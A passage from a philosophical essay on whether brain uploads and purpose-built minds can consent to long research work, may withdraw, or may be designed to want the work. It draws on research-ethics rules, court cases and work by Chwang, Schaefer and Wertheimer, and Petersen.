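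If a study fits none of these categories, the department's Secretary can still approve it after consulting experts and inviting public comment. The study must offer a reasonable opportunity to understand, prevent or alleviate a serious problem affecting children's health or welfare, and follow sound ethical principles. If "uploads" replaced "children" in this rule, a short, careful study of why early emulations suffer might qualify, but five years of general labour by ten uploads would not.

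In every category, researchers must normally also seek the assent of any child capable of giving it. Assent means active agreement, and HHS specifies that a child who merely fails to object has not assented. A board can sometimes waive this requirement, for instance when a study offers an important treatment that the child cannot get elsewhere. Nothing in Ines's terms resembles such a treatment. Her uploads have an adult's ability to agree or refuse, and by day 40 one has refused.

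Ines's terms also fail to provide an advocate for the uploads. Uploads have no legal parents, and the organisation that looks after them also wants their work, so the rules for wards (children in the care of the state or an institution) are relevant. Under those rules, when a study offers wards no direct benefit and carries more than minimal risk, the board must appoint an advocate for each child. The advocate acts in the child's best interests for as long as the child takes part, and must have no other connection with the research, the investigators or the guardian organisation. One person may do this for several children, so a single advocate could represent all ten uploads.

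The project would therefore fail, and redrafting the terms would not give a proxy lasting authority. When a child in a long study comes of age, researchers have to ask for the new adult's own consent to continue. An upload of a competent adult would be able to give or refuse consent within hours or days of waking.

### Brain tissue with no volunteer behind it

Some possible minds, such as brain organoids, could never say whether they consent. Brain organoids are small pieces of brain-like tissue that researchers grow from human stem cells. *Human Brain Organoids and Consciousness* (Niikawa, Hayashi and colleagues, 2022) describes a typical one as at most the size of a pea. None produces any behaviour, and most receive no information from the senses, although one group has grown organoids with light-sensitive cells that respond to light. Some theories of consciousness imply that even existing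 organoids might have experiences, while others imply that no organoid without a body could.

Suppose an organoid developed a mind. Its cells came from a donor who agreed to let researchers use them, but she may not have known that a mind was possible. The argument from continuity doesn't help the researchers, because the organoid does not remember the donor's decision or share her intentions and character. It shares her genes, but sharing genes with someone doesn't bind a person to her promises. So even people who disagree about Ines's uploads can agree that the donor's consent covers the tissue, and that any mind that arose from it would have agreed to nothing.

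Since nobody can ask an organoid what it wants, researchers can only try to protect its interests. Niikawa and colleagues recommend a precautionary principle when theories disagree about whether something is conscious. If treating it as unconscious would do it more harm than good, researchers should assume that it is conscious. They should then ask what kinds of experience it could have, especially whether any could feel good or bad. Niikawa and colleagues think this supports restricting the creation and use of organoids, though they allow that harm to others, such as patients who need new drugs, could be a reason to set the principle aside.

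### Agreeing after waking

The project's best reply is that Ines's uploads can talk, so staff can ask an upload on its first morning whether it still agrees to the terms it remembers signing. If it says yes, it can no longer complain that it has agreed to nothing.

Whether that yes is consent depends on what the upload means by it. If the upload means only that it remembers agreeing, its yes adds nothing to Ines's signature. But if it reads the terms again, understands that it will be the one doing the work, and accepts them, it gives its own consent. In one way it is better placed to consent than Ines was, because it can't expect to be the woman who goes home, though it still has to guess what five years of the work will be like.

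An upload's consent cannot justify its creation, or the time it spends awake before it understands what it is being asked, because consent does not apply retroactively. A patient may thank a surgeon for an operation that nobody authorised, but her thanks don't mean that he had permission. If he was right to operate, it was because she needed the operation and nobody could ask her. A proxy has to approve the upload's creation and its first period awake on the basis of the upload's interests. The upload can consent for itself only once it understands its situation, has had time to think, and can refuse.

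The last of these conditions is the hardest to meet. If the project will switch off an upload that refuses, a yes may show only that the upload would rather work than be switched off. The project would have to offer the upload an acceptable life without the job, and make that offer believable to someone whose surroundings the project completely controls.

Resets create a further problem because they let the project discard a refusal and ask again. An upload restarted from the same file in the same conditions should give the same answer, but staff could change the greeting, the room or the time allowed for questions. If each variation independently had a 20% chance of producing a yes, ten attempts would give an 89% chance of at least one. The upload that finally agreed would remember a single friendly conversation and could sincerely report that nobody had pressured it. An outsider would need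 a record of every start, including those that ended in refusal, before trusting its answer.

Suppose the project does all this properly. An independent board approves the waking, staff offer the upload a decent alternative, nobody resets it, and after a week's thought it agrees to do the five years. On day 40 it asks to stop. If its agreement was a promise and not merely a permission, the upload made that promise itself, so it can't answer the project's complaint by pointing out that Ines was somebody else.

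## The view that the upload made the promise but may not be forced to keep it

An upload that itself made the promise in its first week cannot disown it on day 40, but it may still be free to stop working. On this view, breaking the promise wrongs the project, which may complain and perhaps claim compensation, but may not force the upload to keep working. Most people already think this about human employees. A cook who walks out halfway through a one-year contract may owe the restaurant money, but the owner may not force the cook to stay.

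The view applies whether the upload inherited Ines's promise or made its own after waking. Either way, the upload has made a promise and wants to take it back. Human research subjects who change their minds may leave, and philosophers disagree about whether they can give up that freedom in advance.

### The right to withdraw as it stands

American judges set out *The Nuremberg Code* in 1947, in their judgment on Nazi doctors who had experimented on prisoners. Its ninth clause, which does not mention penalties, lets a subject end an experiment if he has reached a physical or mental state in which continuing seems impossible to him. *The evolution of withdrawal* points out that this is much narrower than the right researchers recognise today, which requires no reason. An upload in despair on day 40 could rely on the clause, but one that was merely bored could not.

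The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* (2024) is broader. It lets participants withdraw their consent at any time "without reprisal", and requires researchers to tell them so. The American regulation known as the Common Rule, published in eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects* (2017), covers research that federal agencies conduct, support or regulate. It requires researchers to tell each subject that she may stop at any time without penalty or loss of benefits she would otherwise be due. The University of Nevada, Reno's *346. Consent and Early Withdrawal or Cessation of Participation* (2021) tells its researchers that a subject doesn't have to explain why she is leaving.

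According to NIH, researchers may keep and analyse the data they already have from someone who withdraws from a study, even if it identifies her, as long as the analysis falls within the plan that the review board approved. In trials regulated by the US Food and Drug Administration, the data must stay in the study's database. In other studies, researchers may choose to leave it out of the analysis if the subject asks.

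Keeping data already collected after a participant withdraws is reasonable for a blood pressure reading, but an upload's saved state is also data on the project's disks. If the project could treat that file as data already collected, it could load it the day after the upload withdrew and put the same mind back to work. Stem cell researchers have a milder version of this problem, since using a donor's cells does not make the donor do anything. *Reconceptualizing the right to withdraw in stem cell research*, a 2026 paper in Research Ethics, notes that cell lines can multiply indefinitely and spread around the world, which makes it hard to carry out a donor's withdrawal.

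### Chwang's argument that people can waive the right

A right is inalienable if its holder cannot give it up, even by free and informed agreement. In *Against the Inalienable Right to Withdraw from Research* (2008), Chwang denies that the right to withdraw is always inalienable. He imagines a safe drug that may raise the level of oxygen in the blood. Each volunteer takes it and wears a clip on one finger for five minutes while the researcher measures the effect. The drug is so expensive that the researcher cannot afford to have anyone take the clip off early, so she will run the study only if the volunteers agree not to. Chwang thinks it is morally permissible for them to make that agreement, but he leaves open what the law should allow.

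1. People can normally waive their rights. Being able to trade a right for something else is a valuable freedom, and holding someone to a waiver is not illegitimate coercion if she accepted it beforehand.
2. Nothing special about research makes the right to withdraw an exception.
3. The reasons for treating certain other rights as inalienable do not apply to this one.

Ines's upload could accept all three steps and still leave. Chwang defends holding subjects to an agreement only if the researchers told them beforehand that they could not withdraw. If nobody mentioned withdrawal, he assumes that they may withdraw. Ines's terms specify how long the work lasts but do not say that an upload may not stop.

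If the project had added that sentence, Chwang would ask why autonomy should count against it. He argues that if autonomy matters enough to justify a right to withdraw, it should also allow people to give up that right. But the woman who signs and the upload that wants to stop both have a claim to run their own lives, even if they are the same person. Ines's agreement would also let an earlier decision overrule a later one for about half a million times as long as the five minutes the finger clip involves.

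Chwang supports his point about coercion with ordinary contracts. A tenant who moves out early may have to pay the remaining rent, and nobody thinks the landlord has coerced her illegitimately. That seems right, but the tenant does move out, so her example supports charging people for leaving more than it supports making them stay. Chwang allows for this, saying that anyone who can waive a right can also agree to pay a penalty for using it, and that a clinic would find it easier to collect a fine than to force somebody to come in for a blood test. The project, however, would find it easier to make an upload stay than to fine it, because it could simply not give the upload an exit, and an upload that owns nothing couldn't pay a fine.

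In the second step, Chwang considers whether waivers exploit people, whether research is too intimate for them, and whether they are too hard to undo. He replies that fairness depends on what the subjects get in return. This counts against the project, which has paid Ines but not her uploads. He adds that most research is not very intimate and that some people don't mind intimate access to their bodies. Ines may be one of them, but the project could read and alter her uploads' memories, and she has no experience of that on which to base an opinion. Waivers may be irreversible, but so are amputations, and doctors respond by making especially sure that the patient wants one. The project could do the same only by asking each upload after it woke.

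In the third step, Chwang considers the worry that if any worker could agree to a longer day, employers might soon demand it of everyone for the same daily wage. He thinks research is different because recruitment is difficult and most volunteers could live comfortably without taking part, so they can refuse bad terms. Ines can refuse them too, but her uploads depend on the project for their surroundings and their continued existence, which leaves them in a much weaker position than the workers in the example.

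### Mill on selling oneself into slavery

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that nobody should be able to sell himself into slavery. He thought the reason to respect a person's choices is to protect his freedom. A man who sells himself gives up all his future freedom, so respecting that choice would defeat the purpose. The argument applies even if the slave is content.

Chwang replies that research subjects give up far less. They may lose the freedom to sleep late on the morning of a blood test, and they get it back when the study ends. He grants that a study would be like slavery if it lasted for its subjects' whole lives and severely restricted what they could do. The right to withdraw might then be inalienable, but he thinks the more important objection would be that nobody should run such a study.

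Ines's terms come close to that exception because they take away nearly all of an upload's freedom, a much greater loss than a missed lie-in. From the moment it wakes until the project stores it five years later, the upload works for the project, speaks to nobody outside, and may lose the memory of any part of its life to a reset. If it is a new person, those five years are its whole life. If it is Ines, the project can answer that she had decades of freedom first and that somebody may start the upload again one day, but the terms don't promise that anyone will.

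### Why a right to leave might have to be unwaivable

Unlike Chwang, McConnell holds in *The Inalienable Right to Withdraw from Research* (2010) that volunteers cannot waive their right to withdraw. One argument for this view is that researchers write the consent forms, and volunteers can only accept or refuse them. If waivers were valid, researchers who worried about people dropping out would add one to the standard form, and anyone who wanted to join would have to sign it. The right would then be missing from the studies that people most wanted to leave.

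Schaefer and Wertheimer (2010), in *The Right to Withdraw from Research*, compare a ban on waiving the right to withdraw to the minimum wage, which would achieve nothing if workers could agree to accept less. The comparison supports a general rule but does not show that every waiver is wrong. Even if Chwang is right that the volunteers with finger clips wrong nobody by agreeing, a review board could be right to ban such agreements. The board would lose a few harmless studies but would not have to tell harmless waivers from harmful ones. Without the ban, it would have to judge waivers by uploads from outside a computer that the project controls.

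McConnell also considers subjects who have finished a survey and seem to have no further interest in what happens to the study. He notes that they may have come to object to it morally and no longer want to be complicit. Suppose the upload discovers on day 40 that the project resets any upload that complains. If it had waived its right to withdraw, it would have to go on helping. If withdrawal carried a penalty, it would be punished for refusing. Chwang accepts, for the sake of argument, that employees might be unable to waive their right to expose wrongdoing, because the public needs to hear about it. He sees no comparable public interest in letting subjects withdraw. But Ines's uploads cannot contact anyone outside, so stopping work may be the only protest they can make.

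Schaefer and Wertheimer ask what makes research different from other commitments, and they find two popular answers unconvincing. The first is that volunteering is an act of generosity, but a man who generously helps a friend move a heavy chest of drawers should not let go halfway down the stairs. The second is that people must keep consenting from moment to moment, but a furniture maker who has contracted to supply 500 beds by June 1 may fairly be charged a penalty if he changes his mind in May. So the upload's wish to stop does not by itself cancel its promise.

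They base the right on five features that together make research distinctive. Nearly all five are more pronounced in Ines's case than in an ordinary trial.

Researchers know more about the risks than subjects do. They could also know more about an upload's mind than the upload does, since they can inspect every stored number, compare ten copies and remember runs that they have erased. The burdens of research are also hard to predict, and nobody has yet experienced anything like Ines's five years, so even careful people may misjudge them.

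Researchers can protect themselves against withdrawals by recruiting extra people, while a subject cannot spread her risk by joining dozens of trials. The project can protect itself even more easily by starting another upload from the scan, if the volunteer has agreed to extra uploads. Over-recruiting normally involves asking more people, but starting another upload creates a mind that would face the conditions the last one wanted to escape.

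The fourth feature is that research involves the body, which societies protect more strictly than property. Schaefer and Wertheimer limit this protection to living flesh, and do not extend it to information about a person or to tissue she has left behind, which they compare to hair on a barber's floor. Taken literally, this limit would leave an upload unprotected, since it has no flesh and consists of stored information. It seems better to decide who is protected by asking why we protect the body. If part of the purpose is to keep other people from interfering directly with someone's sensations and thoughts, an upload needs the protection at least as much as Ines does.

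Finally, the right to withdraw helps the public trust researchers. Few people would volunteer for a scan after hearing that an earlier volunteer's upload had spent five years asking to stop. Schaefer and Wertheimer add, however, that the public also loses something when withdrawals slow down useful research.

They still leave open whether every study needs a right to withdraw. In one of their examples, subjects receive a treatment they could not get elsewhere and then fill in a questionnaire after one, six and twelve months. The results are worthless without the answers, so each subject leaves a deposit, which she gets back after completing all three questionnaires. The questionnaires involve no further risk and few surprises, so the usual reasons for letting people leave freely are weak. An upload that had finished its work could likewise fairly agree to lose a small sum if it skipped a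 final interview. The example is hard to extend to the preceding four years and eleven months of work.

### Courts and forced labour

American and English courts normally refuse to order people to perform personal services, even when they have plainly broken a contract. In the United States, Schaefer and Wertheimer say, someone who breaks an agreement may have to pay compensation but does not ordinarily have to do what she agreed to do. So even if consenting to a trial were a binding contract, a judge would not force the subject to finish it. Courts sometimes order a seller to hand over land, but a judge who ordered an unwilling singer to perform would have to decide whether she was singing badly on purpose, and would be making two people work together after they had fallen out.

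A project could get round these practical problems by measuring an upload's output every second and, if its technicians understood the mind well enough, editing out the resentment. That would hardly make the order more acceptable. The objection remains that people should not have to live under the direct command of someone they want to leave, and effective supervision makes that worse.

The US Supreme Court extended the objection to indirect pressure in *Bailey v. Alabama* (1911). Alonzo Bailey, a Black farm worker, had agreed to work for a year at $12 a month. He took a $15 advance and left after little more than a month. Under Alabama law, leaving without repaying the advance counted as evidence that he had meant to defraud his employer, which was a crime. The Court struck the law down under the Thirteenth Amendment, which forbids involuntary servitude except as a punishment for crime.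 Alabama could not use the threat of criminal punishment to make people work off a debt, even if, like Bailey, they had agreed to do the work.

Suppose the project says that the upload owes it money for computer time and must either work off the debt or be switched off. The upload has no money, and being switched off is worse than Bailey's sentence. The Court's decision would not protect the upload unless the law counted uploads as persons, but the same moral objection applies.

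### Why soldiers may not resign

Armies force people to keep a promise to serve. American recruits typically accept an eight-year obligation, usually serving part of it in the reserves, and a soldier who deserts can go to prison. Most people who reject forced labour accept this, so a supporter of the binding view could ask why researchers should not have the same power over uploads.

The usual defence is that other people's lives depend on soldiers staying. If half a platoon resigned under fire, the rest might die, and an army whose members could leave when fighting started would not deter anybody. This is a good reason to stop soldiers leaving during a battle or a deployment. It is a much weaker reason to stop a clerk leaving a base in peacetime, when the army could manage with notice periods and bonuses, as police and fire services do. American law once let the authorities return deserting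 merchant sailors to their ships by force, on a similar claim of necessity. Congress ended imprisonment for desertion from merchant ships in 1915, and shipowners still found crews.

Even if enlistment is defensible, its defence relies on safeguards that Ines's uploads lack. The recruit signs for himself, gets paid, writes home and goes on leave. He answers to a government that voters can remove. He must refuse clearly unlawful orders, and an American soldier who comes to object to all war can apply for a discharge. The project is a private organisation that pays Ines rather than her uploads, and nobody dies if one upload stops work on day 40. If an upload were guiding a surgeon's instruments, the comparison with enlistment would be fair until the operation ended.

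A closer parallel in medicine is the transplant of animal organs, which might pass new infections to people. *Xenograft recipients and the right to withdraw from a clinical trial* examines the proposal that recipients should have to give up their right to withdraw from lifelong monitoring. The reason for the proposal is again danger to other people. Ines's terms include no such reason for keeping an upload at work.

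### What the project could claim instead

If the project cannot compel the upload to work, it might seek money instead. The project has paid $1.1 million for ten uploads, or $110,000 for each five-year term. An upload that stops on day 40 has done about 2% of its work, so the project has paid roughly $107,600 for work it will not get.

The project cannot collect a debt from an upload with no assets. It could wait for the upload to earn something, but if the only available job were with the project, the debt would make the work compulsory again. A fair system would have to let the claim lapse, as bankruptcy does for people who cannot pay. A project that had treated its uploads decently, by giving them their own share of the fee, would have a remedy, because an upload with $100,000 in an account would have money to forfeit and somewhere to go afterwards.

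Ines does have money, and she could agree to return the fee for unfinished work, much as a parent may guarantee a student's rent. This is fair if she understood the guarantee, and fairer still if the project paid her in instalments and stopped paying when an upload stopped work. Charging her for the project's lost profits as well would be less fair, since she cannot influence the upload or even speak to it.

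Charging Ines would also put pressure on the upload, which remembers her mortgage and loves the people she loves. If it learned that stopping would cost her the house, it might keep working for years out of concern for a family it could not contact. If the upload counts as Ines, stopping would mean paying a penalty through another branch of itself. Even if it does not, continuing would protect someone it knows better than anyone else does. Limiting her liability to money she had not yet received would reduce the pressure but not remove it.

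Schaefer and Wertheimer defend a gentler incentive, the completion bonus. They don't consider losing the bonus a penalty, because a subject who leaves early was never entitled to it. Similarly, someone who commissions a portrait need not pay for an unfinished one. A project could divide $1 million among whichever of its ten uploads finished, so if two stopped, the other eight would get $125,000 each. Schaefer and Wertheimer worry that volunteers overestimate their chance of finishing, and suggest telling them how many people usually drop out, but the first project to run uploads would have no such figure.

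Whether the bonus is an inducement or a threat depends on what it is. Money or a pleasant long holiday would be an inducement. If the project offered to keep running only those uploads that finished, an upload might reasonably think it was already entitled to continued life and see the offer as a threat. People who live in experimental homes face a lesser version of this, because leaving the study can mean losing their home. Mollen (2023) discusses such homes and concludes that making one a participant's main residence is ethically problematic.

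The project may also ask the upload why it wants to stop. Schaefer and Wertheimer think that asking a person this need not violate her autonomy, and that any guilt she feels may be deserved. They are more cautious about trying to persuade her to stay, since a subject may hear a researcher's suggestion as an order. An upload would have particular reason to hear it that way, because the person making the suggestion could also reset it. Somebody independent of the project should be present for the conversation. Afterwards, the project can decline to offer that upload another job, just as researchers may turn down applicants with a record of leaving studies.

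### A short period without withdrawal

None of this rules out Chwang's five minutes. Some tasks cannot stop at an arbitrary moment, and anyone who starts one may have to finish the step she is on. An airline passenger who changes her mind over the ocean has to wait for the plane to land, and this isn't considered kidnapping because the pilot has no safe way to let her off sooner. Researchers who could easily stop an upload but preferred not to would not have that excuse.

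A fixed period could be fair if the upload agreed to it after waking and the task really needed it. Suppose a memory experiment takes three hours and an interruption would ruin the result. An upload that knows what the experiment involves could reasonably promise to stay for three hours in return for something it wants. It would be giving up a small part of its freedom for a time it can imagine, as Chwang says subjects do in ordinary research. If it found the second hour unbearable, the project should still let it stop. Chwang disagrees, and would sometimes hold a subject to her waiver even when continuing seemed impossible to her. The Nuremberg clause seems a better guide here, because the project would lose three hours of data if the upload stopped, while the upload's distress may be severe if it had to continue.

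The agreement would have to measure the period in the upload's time. If the upload ran at sixty times normal speed, a technician's one-hour lunch break would leave it waiting in distress for two and a half days. The project also could not run one period straight into the next, or erase the first and start it again. Five years of three-hour promises would be acceptable only if the upload could refuse each new one.

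The project needs a better reason to ask for a longer period. A week might be defensible for a study of sleep, if the upload still sleeps, but a month would be hard to justify for any work that other uploads could take over. By day 40, the upload would be well past any period the project could fairly have asked for.

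## The case for making minds that want to do the research

A purpose-built research mind is a sentient mind that someone has selected, edited or designed to do or undergo research willingly. An upload that enjoyed the work would be unlikely to ask to stop, so a project could try to avoid disputes about whether uploads may leave by running only minds that want to stay. Defenders argue that making such minds wrongs nobody, since each mind gets a life it likes and would otherwise have had no life.

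### Choosing, timing and editing

The simplest method is to choose a volunteer who is already keen. Suppose the project turns Ines away and scans Tomas, who has wanted to be an upload since childhood and would do the work for nothing. His uploads would start with his unaltered motives, so the link between his consent and theirs is the same as it was for Ines. They might well be happier than hers, like the workers in Hanson's imagined economy who copy themselves willingly. But the keenest volunteers may also be those who, like Egan's Durham, have never taken the drawbacks seriously.

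A project could also get willing uploads by choosing which scan to run. Suppose staff scan Ines on twelve days and ask her each time whether she wants to take part. On eleven days she is undecided. On the other, an hour after hearing a patient describe his illness, she is in tears and says yes. If the project runs only that scan, all ten uploads will wake up moved and willing, and will correctly remember agreeing. They are still linked to Ines's consent, but only to what she said on one evening. The project has selected the answer it wanted, as it would by resetting an upload until it said yes.

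The project could then restart that eager state any number of times. If its defence is that it creates good lives, the repeats may add little to that defence. Kent asks whether running the same life many times is worth proportionally more than running it once, or only about the same. He imagines sealed simulations in which even the chance events are identical. Uploads doing different jobs would soon diverge, but running the same enthusiastic first week a thousand times would come close to Kent's case.

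Editing a mind's motives does the most to weaken its link to anyone's consent. If engineers design a mind with no volunteer behind it, nobody has agreed to anything on its behalf. If they edit Ines's scan before running it, so that the upload finds the work delightful, the project has to decide whether it thinks the upload continues Ines or is someone new. If the upload continues Ines, the project can appeal to her promise, but it has also altered her desires and needs her permission for that. If the upload is someone new, the project has altered nobody's desires, but Ines's promise doesn't bind the upload. The project can't treat the upload as Ines to hold it to her promise and also as someone new to avoid needing her permission for the editing.

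Ines could agree to the edit. People take drugs to stop craving cigarettes, and a person might reasonably want an upload of herself to find five years of work less tedious. She would need to know what the edit was meant to change and how likely it was to change something else.

An edited or designed mind can also sincerely agree for itself after waking, but its agreement would be weaker evidence than usual that the terms were fair. An ordinary worker can turn down a job if the terms are bad, and employers know this. A project that chose the worker's desires could get sincere agreement whether the terms were good or terrible.

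### Petersen's defence of designed servants

In *The ethics of robot servitude* (2007), the philosopher Steve Petersen defends building robots that want to do jobs people find unpleasant. He assumes that the robots would be people in the moral sense and that enslaving them would be wrong. But he thinks slavery requires work against the slave's will, and a robot that has wanted to do laundry since it was created isn't working against its will. He still considers it plainly wrong to change an existing person's desires against their wishes.

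Petersen develops the argument in *Designing People to Serve* (2011) with an imaginary machine called the Person-o-Matic, which makes people to order out of metal or synthetic DNA. One button makes an ordinary baby, which seems no worse than fertility treatment. Another makes someone who dislikes tobacco and loves mathematics. Parents try to raise children like that, so it is hard to see why making one would be wrong. He then supposes someone orders a person with a very strong desire to help cure cancer. If that person counts as a willing servant, Petersen says, he has already shown that people can design servants without wronging them. Further buttons make people who love caring for one family's children, or washing clothes, and he finds no principled reason to rule those out either.

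One worry is that desires installed by a manufacturer do not really belong to the person who has them. Petersen replies that nobody chooses the desires they are born with. Evolution gave humans their hunger, and breeders gave retrievers their love of fetching, yet a retriever really does want to fetch. He imagines humans who, after hundreds of millions of years of natural selection, love art or science much more than people do now. They would presumably be just as free as we are. If the machine then made a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of one of them, it would be odd to call the duplicate less free than the original.

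This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that a desire's origin determines whether acting on it is free. It helps less with a desire so strong that a person could hardly resist it, wherever it came from. Petersen requires that designed people be able to reflect on their desires and reject them, as Gandhi could refuse food, but he allows that their doing so might be about as unlikely as a human giving up eating and sex.

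Petersen also thinks that a life spent satisfying such desires could be a good one. Mill held that some pleasures are higher than others, and that people who have experienced both kinds prefer the higher. Someone built to love laundry might try Shakespeare and still prefer laundry. Even if laundry is a lower pleasure, she could enjoy both, as humans enjoy both food and concerts. In *Is it good for them too?* (2016), on robots designed for sex, Petersen goes further and argues that being designed to serve may be very good for the robot.

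Making a mind that wants to do research is easier to defend than making one that wants to do laundry, provided the mind is the researcher. A mind that spends its life looking for a cure for cancer has an occupation many people would envy. It is harder to defend making a mind that wants to be the research subject, because lying still while somebody else tests one's memory is not one of Mill's higher pleasures, and an engineer would have to build in nearly all of the enjoyment.

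Petersen says he sometimes can't shake the feeling that there is something "ethically fishy" about his conclusion, but he gives the feeling little weight because people have often reacted the same way to anyone unlike themselves. In the earlier paper he recommends a wide margin for error, since anyone able to build willing servants would have a strong incentive to believe that doing so was permissible. Some critics object that such a servant would lack self-respect, and Bales argues in *Against Willing Servitude* that its autonomy would be impaired.

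### Whether the designers are manipulative

Another objection is about the makers' character. Chomanski (2023), in *Should the State Prohibit the Production of Artificial Persons?*, finds Petersen's argument that designed servants are not harmed "quite convincing". But he has held since 2019 that building them shows the vice of manipulativeness. A manipulative person is too ready to steer other people's choices to suit himself. Engineers who give a mind an overwhelming desire to do their work have made its most important choice for their own benefit, before it can make any choices itself. They can have this vice even if the mind lives happily.

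The objection is also a partial reply to Petersen's comparison with evolution. Natural selection gave people their appetites without any plan for those people, whereas researchers have plans for the minds they create. That difference could matter morally even if the desires researchers install are no stronger than the natural ones.

Petersen could reply that parents steer their children too, and that a mother who fills the house with musical instruments isn't usually doing anything wrong. The difference may be one of degree, since a child who hears music every day can still become a dentist, and most parents would let her. A project could avoid steering its minds by leaving their motives to chance and hiring those that wanted the work, but it would then be responsible for all the minds that didn't.

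Chomanski uses some university cases to ask when the law should intervene. In one, a professor wants a gifted student to carry on his work, so he steers her towards graduate school and deliberately doesn't mention that similar students have been happy in law, business and journalism. In another, he slips a mind-control pill into her water. Both are wrong, but Chomanski thinks the pill is much worse because it overrides values and powers of judgement that she had developed independently of him. A newly designed person has no earlier values to override, so he concludes that designing one is unlike giving someone the pill. He thinks the law should generally not criminalize making artificial servants, even if it is immoral, except perhaps when the servants are extremely servile.

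His distinction counts against editing Ines's scan. The scan already holds decades of her values, friendships and habits of judgement, none of which came from the project. Adding a love of memory experiments seems more like drugging the student than designing someone from scratch, although nobody would be awake to notice the change. Selecting Tomas involves nothing like drugging. Picking Ines's most emotional evening is closer to the misleading advice, because it exploits a weakness she already had.

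### The argument that nobody is worse off

Even a manipulative project might not have wronged the mind it made. That is the conclusion of an argument based on the non-identity problem, the difficulty of saying whom an act harms when the person affected would not otherwise have existed. Applied to a purpose-built mind, it goes like this:

1. If the project had not made this mind with these motives, this mind would never have existed.
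2. Its life is worth living.
3. So making it has not left it worse off than it would otherwise have been.
4. An act wrongs someone only if it leaves that person worse off.
5. So making this mind does not wrong it.

Step 1 draws on Kavka's observation in *The Paradox of Future Individuals* that which people will exist depends heavily on the conditions under which others have children. Parfit's essay *The Further Future* applies this to energy policy. In his example, a community chooses a risky source of energy, which raises its standard of living for two centuries but causes a catastrophe that kills and injures thousands of people. The choice also affects who is born, so the victims might never have existed under the safer policy. Step 4 expresses what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* calls the person-affecting intuition, that a bad act must be bad for someone.

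An invented scale can illustrate the argument, with 0 for a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it. The project can make a free mind with a life rated 60, a willing mind bound to the work with a life rated 50, or no mind at all. If it makes the bound mind, that mind can't complain that it missed a life rated 60, because the free mind would have been somebody else. It also can't complain that it would have been better off never existing, because a life rated 50 is well worth living.

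Choosing 50 over 60 may still be wrong. Petersen accepts that an act might be wrong because it produces less well-being than the alternative, even if it harms nobody. So if the project has room for only one mind, perhaps it should make the free one. But if it has room for both, making the bound mind as well adds a second good life, which Petersen thinks is permissible. If it were wrong to add a worthwhile life whenever a better one was possible, most people would have to stop having children.

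Petersen admits that this claim can have unpleasant implications. Parfit showed that, together with other plausible assumptions, it supports what he called the repugnant conclusion, that a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better than ten billion very happy ones. Computers make a small version of this easy to arrange. Sixty-one minds with lives rated 1 have a total of 61, which is more than the single free mind's 60. A project that aimed only for the highest total would run the sixty-one, and might then add more, since copying a file is easy. Petersen says he has no solution to the puzzle.

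The argument is also much weaker once the mind is awake. Suppose that on day 40 the project could lift its restrictions, and the bound mind's life would then rate 60. The same mind exists either way, so keeping it bound makes its life 10 points worse, which is an ordinary harm. This is so even if the project would never have made the mind without expecting to keep it. A farmer who had a son only because he needed another pair of hands has no right to keep him on the farm when he is thirty. Editing an upload that is already running raises no non-identity problem unless the edit is so drastic that the old mind ceases to exist, which would be no better than harming it.

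### The slave child

Philosophers often test the argument with the case of a slave child. A couple who don't want children accept money from a slaveholder to have a child and hand it over. The child's life is hard but worth living, say at 10. Without the deal, the couple would not have had the child. If the five steps are sound, the deal does not wrong the child, a conclusion almost nobody accepts.

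Petersen raises the same difficulty with a fairy tale. The miller's daughter promises her firstborn to Rumpelstiltskin, and without that promise she would never have married the king. Any first child she had otherwise would have been a different child. So if the child would rather live with Rumpelstiltskin than not exist, the promise apparently hurts nobody. Petersen calls this "surely counterintuitive".

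A defender of purpose-built minds can point out that the slave child doesn't want to be a slave, whereas the research mind wants to do research. That is a real difference, but none of the five steps depends on what the mind wants. They apply equally to a mind that hates every minute of its work, as long as the rest of its life makes up for it. So the defender has to rely mainly on the mind's willingness rather than on the non-identity argument.

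She could instead separate making the child from enslaving it. The slaveholder wrongs a child who already exists, and the couple are to blame for knowingly helping him. She can then keep the non-identity argument for the act of creation and still condemn what happens later. This is probably the best reply available, but it gives little support to a project that makes a mind in order to hold it to five years of work. Such a project would act as both the couple and the slaveholder, who are different people in the slave child case.

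Some philosophers reject step 4. Chambers notes in *A Non-Solution to the Non-Identity Problem* that a common response to Parfit is that a person can be wronged without being harmed. A landlord who lets himself in to read his tenant's letters wrongs her, even if he smells gas while he is there and saves her life. If people have a right not to be owned, the slaveholder violates the child's right whether or not the child is glad to be alive. A defender of the project can accept this too and ask which right the project has violated. If the mind has a decent life and can stop when it likes, she may have a good defence. If it can't stop, she is relying on the same excuse as the slaveholder.

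### Benefits that nobody asked for

Another response is that creating someone can be a harm even if her life is good overall. Chambers lists Seana Shiffrin among the philosophers who argue that having a child can harm the child, and adds that someone can hold such a view without thinking people should stop having children.

One defense of the idea distinguishes between rescuing people and giving them extras. A paramedic may break an unconscious man's ribs to restart his heart. She may not break them to put $1 million in his bank account, even if she is sure he would later think it a bargain, because he didn't need the money badly enough to excuse hurting him without asking. A mind that doesn't exist has no need to exist, and nobody can ask for its consent. So whoever creates it imposes the pains of its life in exchange for benefits it didn't need, and that may wrong it even if the benefits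 are larger. On this view, a life that scores 50 overall might contain 80 points of good and 30 of bad, and the good doesn't excuse the bad.

One objection is that this view would condemn every parent. Its defenders can accept that parents always impose something on their children, but say that parents take on heavy duties in return, such as years of care and support. A project could take on similar duties, but it would then find it hard to justify demanding five years of work.

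Defenders have a better reply, which works only for designed minds. If the trouble is the 30 points of pain, an engineer might leave the pain out. A mind that found data analysis absorbing and never got bored would have little to complain of, and in that respect would be luckier than any child. Selecting Tomas or choosing the right evening wouldn't help as much, because even a keen human gets lonely in isolation.

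But some research can't be done unless the subject suffers. For example, a mind that enjoyed its depression would be a poor subject for a trial of antidepressants. Editing a scan can defeat the purpose of milder studies too. Researchers who want to know how ordinary people remember a tedious list of words won't learn much from a mind that finds the list thrilling. The defence therefore works better for minds that carry out research than for minds that are its subjects.

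### When the defence is strongest

Petersen's argument is most persuasive for a mind built from scratch to do safe work it finds absorbing, with plenty of that work available and a real chance to stop. He excludes designing people who will predictably be miserable or who crave tasks that endanger them. He also says it would be wrong to make a designed person do her job if she reasoned herself out of wanting it.

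The project should lose little by letting such a mind leave, because if the design has worked, the mind will hardly ever want to go. If it does ask to stop on day 40, something has probably gone badly wrong, and staff should take the request at least as seriously as a doctor takes a patient who has stopped eating. A project that refused to offer an exit for fear of losing its workers would show that it doubted its own claims about how much they enjoyed the work.

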